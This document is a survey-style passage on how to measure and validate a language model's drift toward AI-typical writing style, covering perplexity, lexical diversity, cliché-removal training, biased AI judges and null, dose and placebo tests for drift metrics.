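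Researchers sometimes measure fluency by computing a model's perplexity on its own output. This measures how predictable the output is to the model that wrote it, so a model that could only write one sentence would get a perfect score of 1. Computing the perplexity with a different language model avoids that problem, but a change in the score may then come from AI style rather than fluency. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026) explain in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* that some AI detectors use perplexity to identify machine-generated text.

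Task benchmarks measure the share of questions a model answers correctly. When the model only picks a letter, its wording hardly affects the score. But in many tests the model reasons in writing first, so a change in its writing habits can change the score. Benchmark scores are also a poor measure of fluency, since a clumsy answer can be correct.

Researchers mostly rely on human readers to judge coherence. Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, had professional copy-editors mark problems in news articles and short answers to search queries. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the copy-editors' agreement was 0.51 on whether a text had a coherence problem, but only 0.24 on tone. Standard automatic metrics did not match their preferences on coherence, fluency or relevance, so these metrics can't replace human readers. Style could mislead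 readers too, because words like "therefore" and "moreover" signal a logical connection whether or not there is one.

Lexical diversity measures how varied the words in a text are. The simplest version, the type-token ratio, divides the number of different words by the total number of words. A sharp fall can reveal that a model has begun to repeat itself, but a rise is harder to interpret. Shan and colleagues compared human texts with texts by eight models in five genres, from Wikipedia articles to stories, and the AI texts averaged about two standard deviations higher on lexical diversity. A rise, which people often read as an improvement, could therefore mean that the model has moved toward AI text.

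This finding and the smaller vocabulary that Terčon and Dobrovoljc reported, mostly from studies of older models, may both be right, though they seem to conflict. A model can avoid repeating words within a text while using the same words in every text.

### A model trained on its own text

*Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language — It Restructures It* (Liu, 2026) shows how badly perplexity and diversity can mislead. Liu started with the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. In each of ten rounds, the model generated 3,000 texts of 256 tokens and then trained on them once. Liu kept the prompts and decoding settings the same, added no human text, and tracked 17 linguistic features chosen in advance.

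| Measure | Change over ten rounds |
|---|---|
| Discourse markers, such as "however" and "moreover" | +126% |
| Hedges, such as "perhaps" | +44% |
| Em dashes | +29% |
| Passive voice | −56% |
| Question marks | −92% |
| Perplexity on its own text | 41.2 → 13.1 |
| Different words per 100 words | 89.2 → 98.0 |
| Average word length, in letters | 4.9 → 6.2 |

The final model's text doesn't show the gains in fluency and vocabulary that the last three rows alone might suggest. One sentence begins with "However", mentions experts and climate change, and raises the question of whether people can "adapt rapidly enough so it can become more dangerous". Perplexity fell because the model's output had become more predictable to the model itself. Diversity may have risen partly because the decoding settings penalised repeated words in every round, so the model trained on text with artificially few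 repetitions.

Liu neither tested the model's accuracy nor had readers rate the texts, so the study can't show how much quality declined. It does show that two common quality measures can improve while a model's use of grammar narrows. The study also examines a special case of drift, in which the source was the model's own earlier output.

To check whether any further training would have the same effect, Liu ran a control with the same settings but gave GPT-2 fresh human web text in each round. The paper describes the resulting changes as near zero. It gives no separate figure for discourse markers, but the fastest change among all 17 features was 0.046 per round on a logarithmic scale, which would compound over ten rounds to a rise of about 58% or a fall of about 37%. Discourse markers may therefore have risen in the control too, but by at most about 58%, compared with 126% under self-training.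 Further training also cannot explain most of the loss of question marks.

Liu proposes that features disappear faster the more nested grammar they need. "However" can go in front of almost any sentence, while a passive or a question requires the model to arrange several parts correctly. The evidence from GPT-2 alone is weak. The correlation between a feature's grammatical depth and its rate of decline was 0.37, which could be chance (p = 0.14), and three shorter runs with different random seeds gave only 0.09 to 0.18. Pooling GPT-2 with four other models raised the correlation to 0.54, with strong statistical support, but only GPT-2 had a human-text control.

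The rise in discourse markers is more robust than the loss of questions. Markers rose in all five models, whereas question marks became 44% more common in one of them, Pythia-1.4B. All 32 prompts were openings of statements, so the continuations were unlikely to contain many questions. Even the rise in markers depended on the decoding settings. When Liu restricted sampling to more probable words, nearly all the features declined, including the simple ones.

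All five models are small and old, with at most 2.8 billion parameters. Larger models might keep their grammar for longer, and models trained on a mixture of human and AI text might change much less.

### Removing markers without damaging the writing

A more direct way to test whether style and quality can move separately is to change the markers on purpose. In the Antislop study, Paech and colleagues trained models to avoid lists of 2,000 to 8,000 overused words and phrases.

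They first let the model write while a program checks its output for listed phrases. When one appears, such as the name "Elara" after "Princess", the program goes back to where the phrase began, lowers the probability of its first token and samples again. Each replacement produces a training example with a rejected token ("Elara") and acceptable alternatives ("Nadia", "Freya").

Paech and colleagues trained gemma-3-12b on these examples with two methods. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard method, raises the probability of one alternative relative to the rejected token. Their method, final token preference optimization (FTPO), does this for several alternatives at once, stops raising an alternative once it leads the rejected token by a set margin, and penalises changes to the scores of all other tokens. The table gives the results. GPT-5 scored the writing quality of short pieces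 out of 100, another model scored long stories, and GSM8K is a test of school mathematics.

| Method and list length | Listed patterns removed | Writing quality | Long stories | Lexical diversity | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0% | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 | 88.8% |
| FTPO, 2,000 | 92% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101 | 87.6% |
| FTPO, 4,000 | 90% | 67.3 | 49.4 | 98 | 88.0% |
| FTPO, 8,000 | 83% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95 | 88.9% |
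| DPO, 2,000 | 82% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91 | 84.7% |
| DPO, 4,000 | 81% | 58.2 | 34.8 | 82 | 86.1% |
| DPO, 8,000 | 81% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 74 | 86.4% |

FTPO removed 83% to 92% of the patterns, and writing quality never fell by as much as 1%. DPO removed 80% to 82% and lowered quality by 4.8 to 13.2 points, although the paper's text puts the loss at 6 to 15. Because DPO removed fewer patterns but lowered quality more, the loss must be a side effect of how DPO changed the model, not a result of the patterns' absence. A gentler DPO setting lowered quality by less than 1% but removed only 75% of the patterns on a shorter list.

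With the shortest list, FTPO also lowered the score for long stories by 3.8 points and accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 59.0% to 55.9%. Neither score fell with the longest list.

Another of their experiments shows why a marker count needs to be paired with a quality measure. When they effectively switched off the rule that stops FTPO at the margin, the model avoided 98% of the patterns, more than any normally trained version, so a marker count alone would rank it as the least AI-like. But its writing quality was 19.6, and its output had degenerated into repetitions of single words.

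No people rated the texts, which weakens the quality scores. One of GPT-5's six criteria was repetition, so removing clichés may have raised the score directly. If GPT-5 also gives higher scores to AI style, removing clichés would have lowered the score. Either bias would apply to both methods, so it is unlikely to explain the gap between them.

The experiment shows that a developer can remove most of a model's markers from fiction with little effect on quality, but not that a model can acquire them just as harmlessly. Training on AI-generated text changes many things about a model at once, so it resembles DPO more than the narrower FTPO. The student models that picked up their teacher's Spanish without needing it to match the teacher's performance are better evidence that a model can gain a habit separately from ability.

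### A decline in quality without AI text

Quality can also fall without any AI-generated text. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained four models on tweets from 2021 to 2023, most of them probably written by people. In the main comparison, the junk tweets were short (under 30 tokens) and popular (more than 500 likes, shares and replies), while the control tweets were long (over 100 tokens) and had no likes, shares or replies. The two sets had about the same number of tokens, and all the models then had the same brief training to follow instructions.

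The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and on a task from the RULER test, finding the most common words in a long text.

| Test | Before | After control tweets | After junk tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, with written reasoning | 77.2 | 72.1 | 57.2 |
| Science questions, answer only | 47.5 | 46.2 | 41.6 |
| Common words in a long text | 91.8 | 83.7 | 52.3 |

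The control tweets also did harm. When the model reasoned in writing, it lost 20 points after the junk tweets and 5.1 after the control tweets, a difference of 14.9. The score fell as the share of junk rose, from 69.3 when half of the tweets were junk to 64.1 when four fifths were. The harm from the control tweets depended on how they were chosen. In a second comparison, which sorted tweets by content quality instead, the model lost only 0.6 points after the control tweets.

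Part of this loss of accuracy is a change in writing habits, because the model learned from short posts to write short answers. When it had to answer directly, it scored 4.6 points lower after junk training than the control did, less than a third of the gap with written reasoning. Xing and colleagues examined the wrong answers and found that, after junk training, the model had left out the reasoning altogether in 84% of them.

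But the damage extended beyond format. When the model criticised and rewrote its own answers, it skipped less of the reasoning but made even more mistakes. Criticism from a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, helped, though it may also have supplied knowledge the damaged model lacked. The model was still 17.3 points behind on the science questions after training on 50,000 examples of instructions and answers, which contained 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk tweets.

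Xing and colleagues did not count AI markers, so the vocabulary may have changed as well. But their experiment shows that a fall in benchmark scores after training on forum posts or tweets is not evidence of drift toward AI text. The Reddit control in the Moltbook study supports the same conclusion. A marker count that is not adjusted for length could even make such a model appear to move away from AI text, since shorter answers have less room for markers.

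### How AI style gets into judgements of quality

Ratings are not a good way to separate quality from style, because style influences both people and language models, and raters differ in which style they favor.

Juzek and Ward's raters slightly preferred abstracts with more AI-favoured words. They chose the version with more of these words 54.5% of the time when it didn't contain "nuanced", but only 46.6% of the time when it did. Juzek and Ward suggest that "nuanced" may have stood out and put people off, as "delve" does. They noticed the pattern only afterwards, so it needs a separate test. If they are right, the same drift could raise ratings until readers learn to spot its markers, and lower ratings after that.

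The choice of readers matters even more. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing and 516 other college-educated readers chose between literary excerpts by people and by AI models. When the models worked from prompts alone, the trained readers favoured the human excerpts for quality by almost eight to one, while the general readers favoured the AI excerpts with odds of 1.82 to 1. A model that drifted toward AI prose could therefore be rated worse or better depending on which readers judged it.

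Raters' judgments also depend on who they think wrote a text. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), people and AI models chose between literary passages by a human author and by GPT-4, sometimes with the labels swapped. Both groups chose an AI passage more often when it was labeled as written by a person, and the effect was about 2.5 times as large for the AI models. Raters should therefore not know whether a model wrote a text, or which model.

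Asking people whether a text sounds like AI does not isolate style either. Shaib and colleagues had their three copy-editors judge whether each text was "slop", a popular term for low-quality AI-generated text. The editors barely agreed, with agreement scores between 0.07 and 0.21 on the scale used for coherence, but their verdicts correlated with coherence and relevance. A rise in "slop" ratings after training could therefore mean that the model had picked up AI phrases or that it had started to go off topic.

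The largest collection of such judgements comes from Wikipedia, where editors can tag pages they think contain AI-generated text. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) studied 11,882 of these tags, 6,046 of which came with a reason, and also surveyed 74 students in Vermont. The reasons mixed word choice and formatting with errors, tone, assumptions about the author and a general sense that something was wrong.

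Students thought a text sounded like AI when it was neutral and unemotional, whereas Wikipedia editors suspected AI when a text was enthusiastic or promotional. Morgenstern and colleagues argue that people often react to writing that doesn't suit its setting, such as an enthusiastic encyclopedia article or a neutral text message from a friend. Some students took errors as a sign of AI, and others took the lack of errors as one.

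Three editors placed 70% of these tags, so they are not thousands of independent judgements. From July 2026, most of the reasons editors gave cited a noticeboard for coordinating the clean-up of AI text, and many of these named no feature of the text. The study did not test whether the tags were correct. Labels like these are a poor replacement for counts when measuring drift, because a model could get more of them by making more mistakes or using the wrong tone for the occasion.

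Language models are cheaper than human raters, but they strongly favour AI-generated text. *AI-AI Bias* (2024) had models choose between two descriptions of the same product, paper or film, one by a person and one by a model. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, re-analysed the project's final data. The five models tested each chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones between 77% and 95% of the time, while human judges did so 36% of the time.

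Żatuchin's analysis suggests that using a judge from a different company than the source wouldn't reduce this bias much. Models favoured their own text by only 1.9 percentage points (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6) after the analysis accounted for how much the judges as a group liked each model's text and how much each judge liked AI text in general. Because the judges' preference for AI text is mostly shared, a model that drifts toward AI text of any kind could get better scores from almost any AI judge without having improved.

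Language models used as judges favour their own answers partly because the text is familiar to them. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that most models rated a response higher when its text was more predictable to them (had lower perplexity), whether or not they had written it, and that this tendency was stronger in models than in people. Familiarity does not fully explain the preference, however, because *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that judges still favoured their own answers to coding problems when the comparison included only low-perplexity answers.

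### Scoring both on the same outputs

Style affects every quality measure, so the safest approach combines several measures with a direct test of what the markers contribute. It has three steps.

The first method is to have the starting model, the trained model and the control model answer the same prompts, and to score every answer for both markers and quality. If drift were measured on essays and accuracy on multiple-choice questions, it would be unclear whether the two changes occur in the same text. Some of the prompts should have answers that a program can check, so that style does not affect the accuracy score. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes research that uses such tasks to tell whether a judge that prefers its own family's answers is biased or right. People should rate the answers for fluency without knowing where they came from, and the raters should include both experienced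 and ordinary readers.

The second step is to compare answers of equal quality. The simplest way is to keep only the prompts that both models answered correctly and measure the drift again. If "highlight" still rises from 3% to 7% on these prompts, wrong answers can't explain the rise. The study of rubric-based evaluation similarly compared each judge's own answers only with those of models in the same third of the quality ranking.

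The third step is to remove the markers and see whether the quality score moves. An editor or a language model rewrites the trained model's answers in plainer words with the same content, and new raters score them. *DynaCF* (2026) applies this idea to reward models, which are models that score answers during preference training. It rewrites the preferred answer to neutralise formatting, length or tone, and then computes how far the answer's lead over a rejected one changes,

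Δ = | m − m′ |,

where m is the lead before the rewriting and m′ the lead after it. It also records whether the rejected answer now wins.

To explain a change in quality, we need to know whether removing the markers raises or lowers ratings, as well as by how much. Suppose raters give the starting model's answers 65 points and the trained model's 70. If the trained model's answers drop to 66 when their markers are removed, the markers account for four of the five points gained. If they stay at 70, the improvement may be real, and at least it didn't come from the listed words.

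Rewriting can itself make a text better or worse, so the researcher should rewrite the starting model's answers to a similar extent for comparison. The researcher should then check that the content is unchanged and count the markers again, because a language model used for rewriting may replace "delve" with another word it overuses. *Style over Substance?* (2026), which studies how writing style affects AI reviewers of research papers, uses established linguistic measures to check that its rewritten papers have the intended style. The researcher can also run the test in reverse, adding the markers to the starting model's answers to see whether they raise or lower the score of text that is otherwise the same.

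Removing the listed words does not remove all of the style. Żatuchin cites a study by Chen and colleagues in which rewriting two answers in the same style reduced models' preference for their own answers by only a third to a half. The remaining preference may come from differences in style that the rewriting did not remove, or from the content.

A better test for accuracy is to suppress the markers while the model writes, using the backtracking program from the Antislop study. If the trained model answers 60% of the questions correctly both with and without the markers, the markers are not causing the mistakes. If accuracy rises to 70% without them, some of the markers may be displacing useful reasoning. The starting model needs the same test, in case the program itself affects accuracy.

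### When adjusting for quality misleads

Replacing these steps with a regression that controls for each answer's quality score can show drift that doesn't exist or hide real drift, because training can change quality too. Comparing equally good answers, as in the second step, carries the same risk.

An invented example shows how false drift can arise. Suppose half of 1,000 prompts are easy and half are hard, and the hard ones ask for scientific summaries, where "highlight" is common. The starting model and the trained model both use the word in 2% of their answers to easy prompts and 10% of their answers to hard ones. Each therefore uses it in 60 of its 1,000 answers, so there is no drift. But the starting model answers only the easy prompts well, while the trained model answers all of them well.

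| Model | Good answers to easy prompts | Good answers to hard prompts | "Highlight" among all good answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting | 500 | 0 | 10 of 500 (2%) |
| Trained | 500 | 500 | 60 of 1,000 (6%) |

The word seems to be three times as common in the trained model's good answers as in the starting model's, but only the trained model answered the hard prompts well, so the comparison is between different kinds of text. Keeping only the prompts that both models answered well solves the problem here, and the word's rate is then 2% for both. But this also discards every hard prompt, so the result holds only for easy ones.

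Adjusting for quality can also hide real drift. Suppose the source consists of well-organised explanations, and training on them teaches the model to explain things step by step and to end with "in conclusion". This both improves its answers and changes its vocabulary. Comparing only equally good answers would match the trained model's typical answers with the starting model's rare step-by-step ones. If those also end with "in conclusion", the drift would seem to vanish, even though the model uses the phrase more often than before. The adjusted figure estimates how much the vocabulary would have changed if quality had not, rather than how much it did change, and estimating this requires assumptions beyond the data on the two models.

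The quality score may also partly reflect the style that the adjustment is not meant to remove. If an AI judge adds five points for AI-sounding prose, a trained model's answer that scores 70 is only as good as a starting model's answer that scores 65. Matching answers by score would then treat the trained model's worse answers as equal to the starting model's better ones.

The main result should therefore be the drift over all prompts, unadjusted for quality, alongside the change in quality on the same prompts. Researchers can safely adjust for things that training can't affect, such as a prompt's subject and difficulty, if they rate difficulty before seeing the models' answers.

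## How is a drift metric validated?

A drift score is only useful if the same procedure would give a score near zero for a model that hadn't changed. The score should also rise as the known amount of source text increases, and it should still work on markers and prompts not used to build it. It shouldn't respond to changes it isn't meant to measure, such as a change of subject. Most of the studies below tested related measures, such as the distance between a model's style and human style, so they are better evidence of how to run these tests than of how well drift metrics pass them.

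### When nothing has changed

The simplest null test compares a model with itself. The starting model answers the same prompts twice, and the second set of answers replaces the trained model's. In the invented example, "highlight" appears in 3% of the starting model's windows and 12% of the source's. With 1,000 windows in each set, chance alone would produce a drift of up to about 1.5 percentage points in either direction, or 17% of the gap to the source. A metric that squares each word's change can't score zero on this test, because random increases and decreases both add to the total. Its score for two samples from the same model is the baseline for interpreting its other scores.

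Juzek measured the noise in the ranking of overused words in English news. When GPT-4.1-mini continued the same 100,000 half-sentences again at temperature 0, the new ranking correlated with the old one at 0.995. With a different sample of sentences, the correlation was 0.96, so repeating the same prompts understates the noise.

It also doesn't measure how much results vary between training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes fine-tuning runs that differed only in their random seed, which set the order of the data and the starting values of the adjustment to the model. On a test with 1,000 questions, the choice of questions alone gave an error of ±3.4 percentage points, and the variation between runs was about twice as large. That test measured accuracy rather than drift, but if the same ratio held for "highlight", the interval around its 4-point drift would widen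 from ±1.9 to about ±4.2 points.

Marker words may vary more between training runs than most words do. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared small models that differed only in their seeds. The models' predictions diverged more for rare words than for frequent ones, and more for nouns, verbs and adjectives than for function words. For rare words, the models ended up less alike than they had been before training. These models were trained from scratch, so two fine-tuning runs that begin from the same model should differ less. But most markers are fairly rare content words, so a null test should use the markers themselves, not the whole vocabulary.

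*Signal and Noise* (2025) defines seed noise as the standard deviation of the final scores across training runs. Because training several models is expensive, it proposes a substitute, the variation among the last few saved copies of the model from a single run. For drift, this is a useful minimum, since copies from one run share the same starting values and data order and so may vary less than separate runs do.

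### Two halves of the same human text

Human writing can also provide a null test. If a researcher randomly splits a collection of human-written texts into halves, the metric should show no difference between them. Splitting each text in the middle is a harder test, because people may write differently towards the end.

*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* uses the variation between the two parts of human texts as its unit of measurement. The researchers gave models the first 500 words of each text and compared their continuations with the human author's. They scored the English texts on six dimensions of style, which combine 67 grammatical and lexical features. For each dimension, a model's score is

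b = average of (v_human,2 − v_model) / standard error of (v_human,2 − v_human,1),

where v is a text's position on the dimension, and 1 and 2 are the first and second parts of the human text.

In English, the second parts of the human texts were on average 1.5 points closer than the first parts to the informational end of the dimension that runs from involved, conversational writing to informational writing. A comparison between a model's continuation and the human opening would have counted this difference as a change of style. In Czech, none of the differences between the parts was significant.

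This unit makes scores from different collections hard to compare, including the study's much higher scores for Czech, because a standard error normally shrinks as the number of texts grows. Suppose a model's style is 5 points from the human author's, and the difference between the two human parts has a standard deviation of 5. With 100 texts, the standard error is 0.5 and the model scores 10. With 400 texts, the standard error is 0.25 and the same model scores 20. A drift metric could instead use the standard deviation between repeated training runs, which doesn't shrink as the sample grows.

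When researchers measure human writing over time, they can check a drift metric on the years before ChatGPT, when it should find no excess. In *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts*, the researchers at first found words at 30 times their expected frequency in one of those years, because the journals covered by the data and the headings inside abstracts had changed. After they corrected for both changes, the apparent excess for their set of markers was between −0.8 and 2.9 percentage points in the years before ChatGPT, compared with 33.0 points in 2026.

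### A known dose of source text

A metric that always gave zero would pass every null test, so it also needs a test with a known change. The easiest way to create one is to mix texts. If 250 of the starting model's 1,000 windows are replaced with windows from the source, "highlight" should appear in about 5.25% of the mixed set, and the share of the gap closed should be 25%. In any mixture, the share of the gap closed should equal the share of source text. A scale that reaches its maximum at three times the human rate would fail this test because, with a human rate of 2%, it would stop rising once a third of the windows came from the source.

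Kour, Ackerman and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Measuring Tools*, used this design to test eight measures of the distance between two collections of text. They mixed two collections A and B, such as banking queries and requests to a chatbot, in k steps. At step i, a mixture of n texts contained

n × (i − 1)/(k − 1)

texts from B and the rest from A. They then checked whether the measured distance between two mixtures rose with the number of steps between them, whether it rose in a straight line, and how much it varied between pairs the same number of steps apart. With 12 steps, a measure based on word counts had rank correlations of 0.87 and 0.96 with the true number of steps, for two pairs of collections.

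But the same measure did worse when the change came from training. Kour and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on 1,000 news headlines at a time and had it write about 1,000 new ones after each round. For comparison, they measured the distance between two random samples of the human headlines. The word-count measure tracked the model's gradual approach to human headlines less well than other measures did. A measure based on how steeply word frequencies fall from common to rare words even showed the model moving away from them. The true distance after each round is unknown, so the test can't establish exactly how wrong any measure was. But it does suggest that a drift metric that passes the mixing test also needs to be tested on models trained on different amounts of text.

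Such a test should include text meant to move the model in the opposite direction. In *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on text that amplified, weakened or reversed the evidence for a grammatical preference, roughly the preference for "explained it to her" over "explained her it". They used a fourth version as a control and trained each version with five seeds.

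| Training text | Average change in preference | Range across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Amplified | +0.73 | +0.66 to +0.84 |
| Weakened | −0.43 | −0.49 to −0.38 |
| Reversed | −0.29 | −0.35 to −0.24 |
| Control | +0.03 | −0.02 to +0.06 |

The score moved in the predicted direction with every seed and stayed near zero in the control. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by less than 5% in all four versions, so general damage to the model probably doesn't explain the result. This test covered grammar in a small model, but similar results for markers would make a drift metric much more credible.

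### New texts, markers and prompts

Juzek and colleagues ran several checks on the Lexical Alignment Score, which measures how far a model's word use is from people's. They first scored another 8,400 PubMed abstracts and got results very similar to the original ones. But the instruct version of Yi-1.5 got the same score as human text (0.0304). Its vocabulary is unlikely to match people's exactly, so the total score probably misses differences that the scores for individual words would show.

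They also repeated the calculation with four more random seeds. The average over all models stayed between 0.03275 and 0.03283, a range about 3% as large as the gap between the models and human text. Because the models wrote at temperature 0, the seed probably affected little besides where the 50-word windows fell. The check shows that window placement hardly affects the average, but not that another training run would give the same score.

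Finally, they compared the overused words they had found with earlier lists. They had found all 8 words that Geng and Trotta discussed in 2024, all 32 on a list by Galpin and colleagues, and 240 of the 291 on a list by Kobak and colleagues.

This agreement is weak evidence that the score is valid. The score and the earlier lists all concern scientific English, so the score could agree with the lists there and still fail on other kinds of text. The number of matches also depends on how many words count as overused. If half the vocabulary did, about 146 of the 291 words would match by chance. Looking up a set of ordinary words in the same way would show how many chance matches to expect. For a newer model, agreement with old lists can be a bad sign, since the lists go out of date. Finding the right words also doesn't show that the score measures the size of a change correctly. Juzek and colleagues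 list testing with controlled amounts of a bias as work still to be done.

For drift, the markers also need testing on a held-out part of the source. Brach and colleagues counted 34,905 authors on Moltbook, most with fewer than ten posts but some with up to about 5,000. If the researcher divides the posts at random, the same prolific agents will appear in both parts, and their personal habits will seem to be confirmed as markers. Dividing the posts by author avoids this.

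Terčon and Dobrovoljc recommend using several prompt wordings, because the wording can change the linguistic features of the output. In the benchmark of stylistic variation, GPT-3.5 Turbo's style with ChatGPT's long instruction was closer to that of newer OpenAI models than to its own style with a short instruction. If a drift score changes sharply with a new wording or genre, it applies only to the model's behaviour on the original prompts.

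### Placebo words

A metric may also respond to changes that affect all words, such as longer texts or a more formal genre. Researchers can detect this by applying the whole procedure to placebo words, which resemble the markers but are not expected to move toward the source.

Saad and Ting (2026), in *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, tracked 38 marker words, ten ordinary astronomy words, such as "galaxy", and 15 placebo words about as frequent as the markers, such as "considerable" and "typical". They treat any AI use that their method detects from the astronomy or placebo words as a false positive. They also checked 392 papers whose authors disclosed using a language model. In these papers, the markers appeared 2.6 to 6.8 times as often as expected without AI, and the astronomy words only 1.05 to 1.2 times as often.

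Rare words fluctuate more than common ones, so *War in the Abstract* (2026), which studies military language in science, uses separate placebo lists for rare, medium and common terms. Juzek matched words by part of speech instead. Across 34 languages, these matched words became 2.5% less frequent in the news after ChatGPT's release, while the AI-associated words became more frequent. Anderson and colleagues note that many AI-associated words were already becoming more common before 2022, so matching words by their earlier trends would also help in studies of human writing.

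A placebo can contain some of the effect being measured. Saad and Ting's placebo list includes "significant", a word that Geng and Trotta found rising in preprint abstracts as AI use spread. If placebo words rise for the same reason as the markers, subtracting their rise removes part of the real change. *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (2026) describes a similar problem with authors instead of words. Its placebo groups of supposed AI users, created with random and keyword-based flags, contained 1.3 to 1.5 times as many real AI users as chance would predict. A placebo result as large as the main one therefore didn't prove the main effect false.

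Researchers can largely avoid this problem by choosing placebo words that the source and the starting model use equally often. If such a word appears in 3% of both sets of windows, and in 4% of the model's windows after training, the source's preference can't explain the rise. The comparison has to be in percentage points, because the share of the gap closed is undefined when there is no gap.

### Shuffled dates, single topics and platform-wide trends

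Another approach is to look for ways a result could be false and test each one. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* does this for communities of AI agents, not for models before and after training. The researchers followed 42 Moltbook forums for 18 weeks to see whether the posts within each forum became more similar in meaning. Similarity rose in 23 forums, significantly in 12 of them, and fell significantly in eight. The table shows three of their tests and how one could adapt them to a drift metric.

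| Test | Result | Equivalent for drift |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the dates of the posts 1,000 times | The real trend was higher than every shuffled one in 22 of 42 forums | Swap the labels "starting" and "trained" at random within each prompt |
| Compare only posts on the same topic | Similarity rose in 103 of 170 topic groups, and 27 trends were significant | Compute drift separately for each subject |
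| Remove the platform's average change each week | Similarity rose in 32 of 42 forums, significantly in 21 | Subtract the control model's change |

The shuffled-date test is weaker evidence than it seems. Shuffling individual posts makes all the weeks nearly alike, so the shuffled trends are close to zero. A few unusual weeks near the end could then make the real trend larger than all 1,000 shuffled ones, even without a steady rise. Shuffling whole weeks would be a stricter test. The comparison within topics is also only moderately convincing, since about 85 of the 170 groups would show a rise by chance. Removing the platform's average change strengthened the finding, because posts across the platform were becoming more varied.

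Swapping labels works better for drift if each prompt is an independent unit. In the earlier example with one window per prompt, only the trained model wrote "highlight" for 55 prompts and only the starting model did for 15. Random swaps would give differences centred on zero, with a standard deviation of √70, or about 8 prompts. The real difference of 40 is almost five times that standard deviation.

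Even a finding that passes these tests can be misinterpreted. The rising similarity seems to reflect which agents joined and stayed, rather than agents gradually adopting their forum's language. New agents already wrote like the forums they joined, and those that fitted in stayed longer. When the researchers looked only at agents active in at least 10 of the 18 weeks, none of the forums that had converged showed a significant rise. A drift score could change for a similar reason if the trained model refuses some prompts or gives answers too short to count. Both models' scores should therefore cover the same prompts, and the researcher should check how many prompts this leaves out.

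### What a report should state

To repeat a measurement of drift, other researchers need at least the following:

- the exact versions of the starting, trained and control models, the amount of text each was trained on, the training settings, and the number of runs with their seeds
- the origin and dates of the source and the human reference, with any filtering and the way the texts were divided
- the full lists of markers and placebo words, how the researchers chose them, and whether they fixed the lists before seeing the trained model's output
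- every prompt and system instruction, the decoding settings, the number of answers per prompt, and the prompts left out
- the cleaning rules, the software that identified word forms, the window length, the smoothing and the formula for the score
- the raw counts for each word in each body of text, with intervals that treat prompts and training runs as the units
- the scores from the null, dose, held-out and placebo tests, including any that failed

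If a result depends on a debatable choice, researchers should report the result under each reasonable alternative. Saad and Ting estimate that 54% of astronomy papers from 2025 show traces of AI assistance, but the figure rises to as much as 80% under other assumptions about how often the markers would have appeared without AI. Other changes to the method lower it to 36%.

Releasing the generated texts is also worthwhile because commercial models become unavailable and lists of markers go out of date. Anyone with the texts can count the markers in them again using a new list.
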